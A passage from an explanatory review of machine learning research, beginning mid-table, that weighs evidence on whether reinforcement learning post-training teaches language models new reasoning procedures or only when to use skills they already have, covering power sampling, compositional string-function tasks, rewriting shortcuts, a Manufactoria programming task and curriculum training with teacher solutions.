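|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
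| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO in both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature alone produced most of this improvement, which suggests that the base models initially scored poorly partly because sampling was too random. The rewriting steps added 6 to 8 points. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5, is weaker evidence because GRPO had made that model worse and Phi-3.5 wasn't a base model.

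Power sampling also kept the answers varied. On MATH500, it beat GRPO whenever the model had more than one attempt, and it matched the base model when given many attempts. It used about nine times as many tokens per answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later method of the same name that aims at the same distribution. It matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

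These results are good evidence that Qwen's base models already assign high probability to many correct solutions of ordinary math problems. They are less informative about difficult problems. Zhang and colleagues found that the same method gave Qwen3-4B little or no benefit on AIME problems. A method that favors probable answers will also have trouble with problems whose correct solutions are improbable, and those are the problems where training might add something new.

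### Longer training and interaction

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged training lets models reach answers that their starting versions cannot. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened on tasks where the starting model did badly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

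The starting model thus had little success on these tasks, and *ProRL* mainly added more reinforcement learning. A new behavior is therefore possible, but the training data covered many kinds of task, and Sun and colleagues note that such a mixture makes it hard to isolate what a model discovered and why. The *ProRL* model could have learned a new strategy for the puzzles, or become reliable at small steps that it used to get wrong. The number of training steps can't be the only factor, since pass@256 fell as training continued in Yue and colleagues' run.

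Yue and colleagues also suggested that models might learn more if they could interact with an environment over several turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this with tests on agents, which are models that take an action, see the result and then choose the next action. With each of three training algorithms, the trained models stayed ahead of their starting versions as the number of attempts grew. The starting models included the version of Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1, so these results don't isolate what a base model lacks. They do show that the starting model doesn't always catch up with the trained one, although it did on the single-answer problems that Yue and colleagues tested.

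### Combining functions the model already knows

Mathematics benchmarks make it hard to tell what a base model already knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task that let them control what the model knew beforehand. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Suppose one function reverses a string and another deletes its vowels. Applying them in that order to "tiheass" gives "ssaehit" and then "ssht". The model has to predict the result without running any code.

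Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the individual functions through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on its own correct solutions. The prompts included the functions' definitions when the model generated these solutions, but only their names during training. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward for the correct final string, on only some of the functions. The tests combined the others.

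Training with GRPO on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two functions and near zero on combinations of three or more. After GRPO on combinations of two, the model reached 64% accuracy on new combinations of two and about 27% on combinations of three. Its accuracy on combinations of four rose from 1% to 15%, although it had never trained on combinations that long. Rejection fine-tuning on the same combinations of two gave only 15% accuracy on new ones and at most 2.6% on combinations of three.

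On these harder combinations, the trained model kept a large advantage even when both models had many attempts. On the easy ones, the starting model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide a new skill. The skill also carried over to Countdown. After learning to combine string functions, a model that knew the basics of the game reached 35% on puzzles with three numbers, without training on such puzzles.

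The starting model already knew the individual functions, and the experiment added a reward for combining them. Whether learning to combine them counts as learning "when" depends on how broadly the word is defined. Applying the second function to the output of the first is partly a matter of doing known steps in the right order, which Venhoff and colleagues include in "when". But the model also had to keep track of the intermediate string over several steps, which it had rarely managed before. If "when" includes every new way of combining steps, it includes most of what people mean by learning a new method.

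Other experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning needs prior training to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to chains of three to five parts if the model had been fine-tuned on data that included chains of two. Without those chains in the data, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual calculations. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast for combinations of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on combined examples, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

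These results conflict less than they appear to. When Yuan and colleagues began rewarding Llama for solving combinations of two functions, it could already solve some of them, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce. The models that failed to improve apparently produced too few correct answers. Training on separate skills also often fails to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

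### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Its pretraining data contained only single steps, such as "bae" to "bc".

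In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular symbol within 256 tokens. Three-fifths of the training problems had a step-by-step solution that fit within this limit. The rest needed one or two more steps than the limit allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as reducing "bae" directly to "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. Because the rules were known, the researchers could check whether each shortcut was valid.

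With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 3 of 16 test problems that were one step too long, 1 of 16 that were two steps too long, and none of 32 that were longer still. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Early in training, it got better at single steps. It began using valid shortcuts more often around training step 5,000, and they outnumbered single steps by about training step 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

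Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods treat failure. Rejection fine-tuning imitates everything in a successful answer, including steps that contributed nothing. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes a step more common if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and less common in the opposite case. This qualifies an earlier point about GRPO. A pointless "wait" gains from each correct answer that contains it, but if it is just as common in failures, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

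The pretrained model already had all the single steps, and the experiment added a reward and a limit that made shortcuts necessary. Each shortcut is equivalent to a series of old steps, so the knowledge behind it wasn't new, but taking it as a single step was. The model had been trained to write "bae → bc → a", and it learned to write "bae → a". This changed how the model solves the problem. Better timing of the old steps would not have been enough, because they didn't fit within the limit. The team found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits, so it isn't limited to tiny models.

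### A task the model had never solved

Sun and colleagues looked for a task on which the starting model failed completely. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, into a new programming language. A program can read and remove the color at the front of the tape, add a color at the end, and send the robot to the next instruction. In one family of problems, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

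GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, because every answer earned 0. The researchers instead began with about 100 steps in which the model earned partial credit for each test case its program passed. After this, some of its programs were fully correct, though fewer than 1%. The researchers then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed almost unchanged for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test problems. Machine learning researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau "grokking".

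Failing all 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability, since a model that succeeded once in 20,000 attempts would probably have shown the same result. Still, a success rate that low is not useful, and GRPO without the warm-up did not find a solution. The model could already program, the prompt explained the new language, and recognizing a pattern with a fixed set of states is a standard computer science exercise. But the model lacked a way to do this with the game's unusual instructions. Partial credit helped from outside by making the reward more informative, but nobody showed the model a solution.

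This is the best evidence in this group that training taught a model a new procedure, rather than when to use one it already had. Nothing in the model's 12,800 failures suggests that it already knew how to write these programs. However, neither this experiment nor Yuan and colleagues' started from a pure base model. Both show what reinforcement learning can add to a model that has already learned to follow instructions, which may be more than it can add in a zero-RL run.

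The recipe also has limits. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* problems, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Training on easier families could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar enough to the target. Training on problems with other kinds of patterns worked, while training on equally difficult number problems did not. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) likewise found that adding easier problems could make a previously unsolvable task learnable.

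Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate features, such as moving containers and gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. When the problems required a qualitatively different idea, such as recognizing that certain starting conditions make the motion repeat exactly, its success rate stayed near zero.

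### A few dozen solutions from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with unsolved problems more directly, by having a stronger model demonstrate solutions to some of them. They repeated three steps three times:

1. The model attempted each of about 1,950 math problems 256 times.
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model had solved only after many attempts or not at all, and the model learned to imitate them.
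3. The model trained with GRPO on a selection of problems matched to its current level.

The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. For base Qwen2.5-7B, the curriculum raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 45.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning didn't change it.

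Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of them. This count overstates the progress. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of its attempts will fail 256 times in a row almost half the time, so the starting models would probably have solved some of these problems with another 256 attempts. The trained models also failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The net drop in unsolved problems, from 538 to 350, is a fairer measure.

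Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. One starting model, a thinking model from DeepSeek, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt, which suggests that many of its answers were incomplete or in the wrong format. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. Learning to finish an answer could raise pass@256 as well as accuracy.

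Cai, Fang and colleagues' main addition was a few dozen solutions from an outside teacher. They told the teacher to check its work about halfway through each solution, briefly consider another approach and test for consistency at the end. The solutions therefore demonstrated reflection as well as mathematics, much like the examples Gandhi and colleagues used to prime Llama for Countdown. So few solutions can't teach much mathematics, so they may mainly have led the model to try methods it seldom used, or they may have taught it kinds of checks it could not perform before. Researchers could test these two explanations by replacing the teacher's solutions with equally long ones that contain no checks, and seeing whether GRPO still makes the same problems solvable.

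The result doesn't refute the claim that reinforcement learning by itself teaches only when to use existing skills, because the model also had a teacher. But it may limit how far that claim applies to thinking models in general, because DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand worked examples before its main round of reinforcement learning. That is about a hundred times as many as any model here received in one round.
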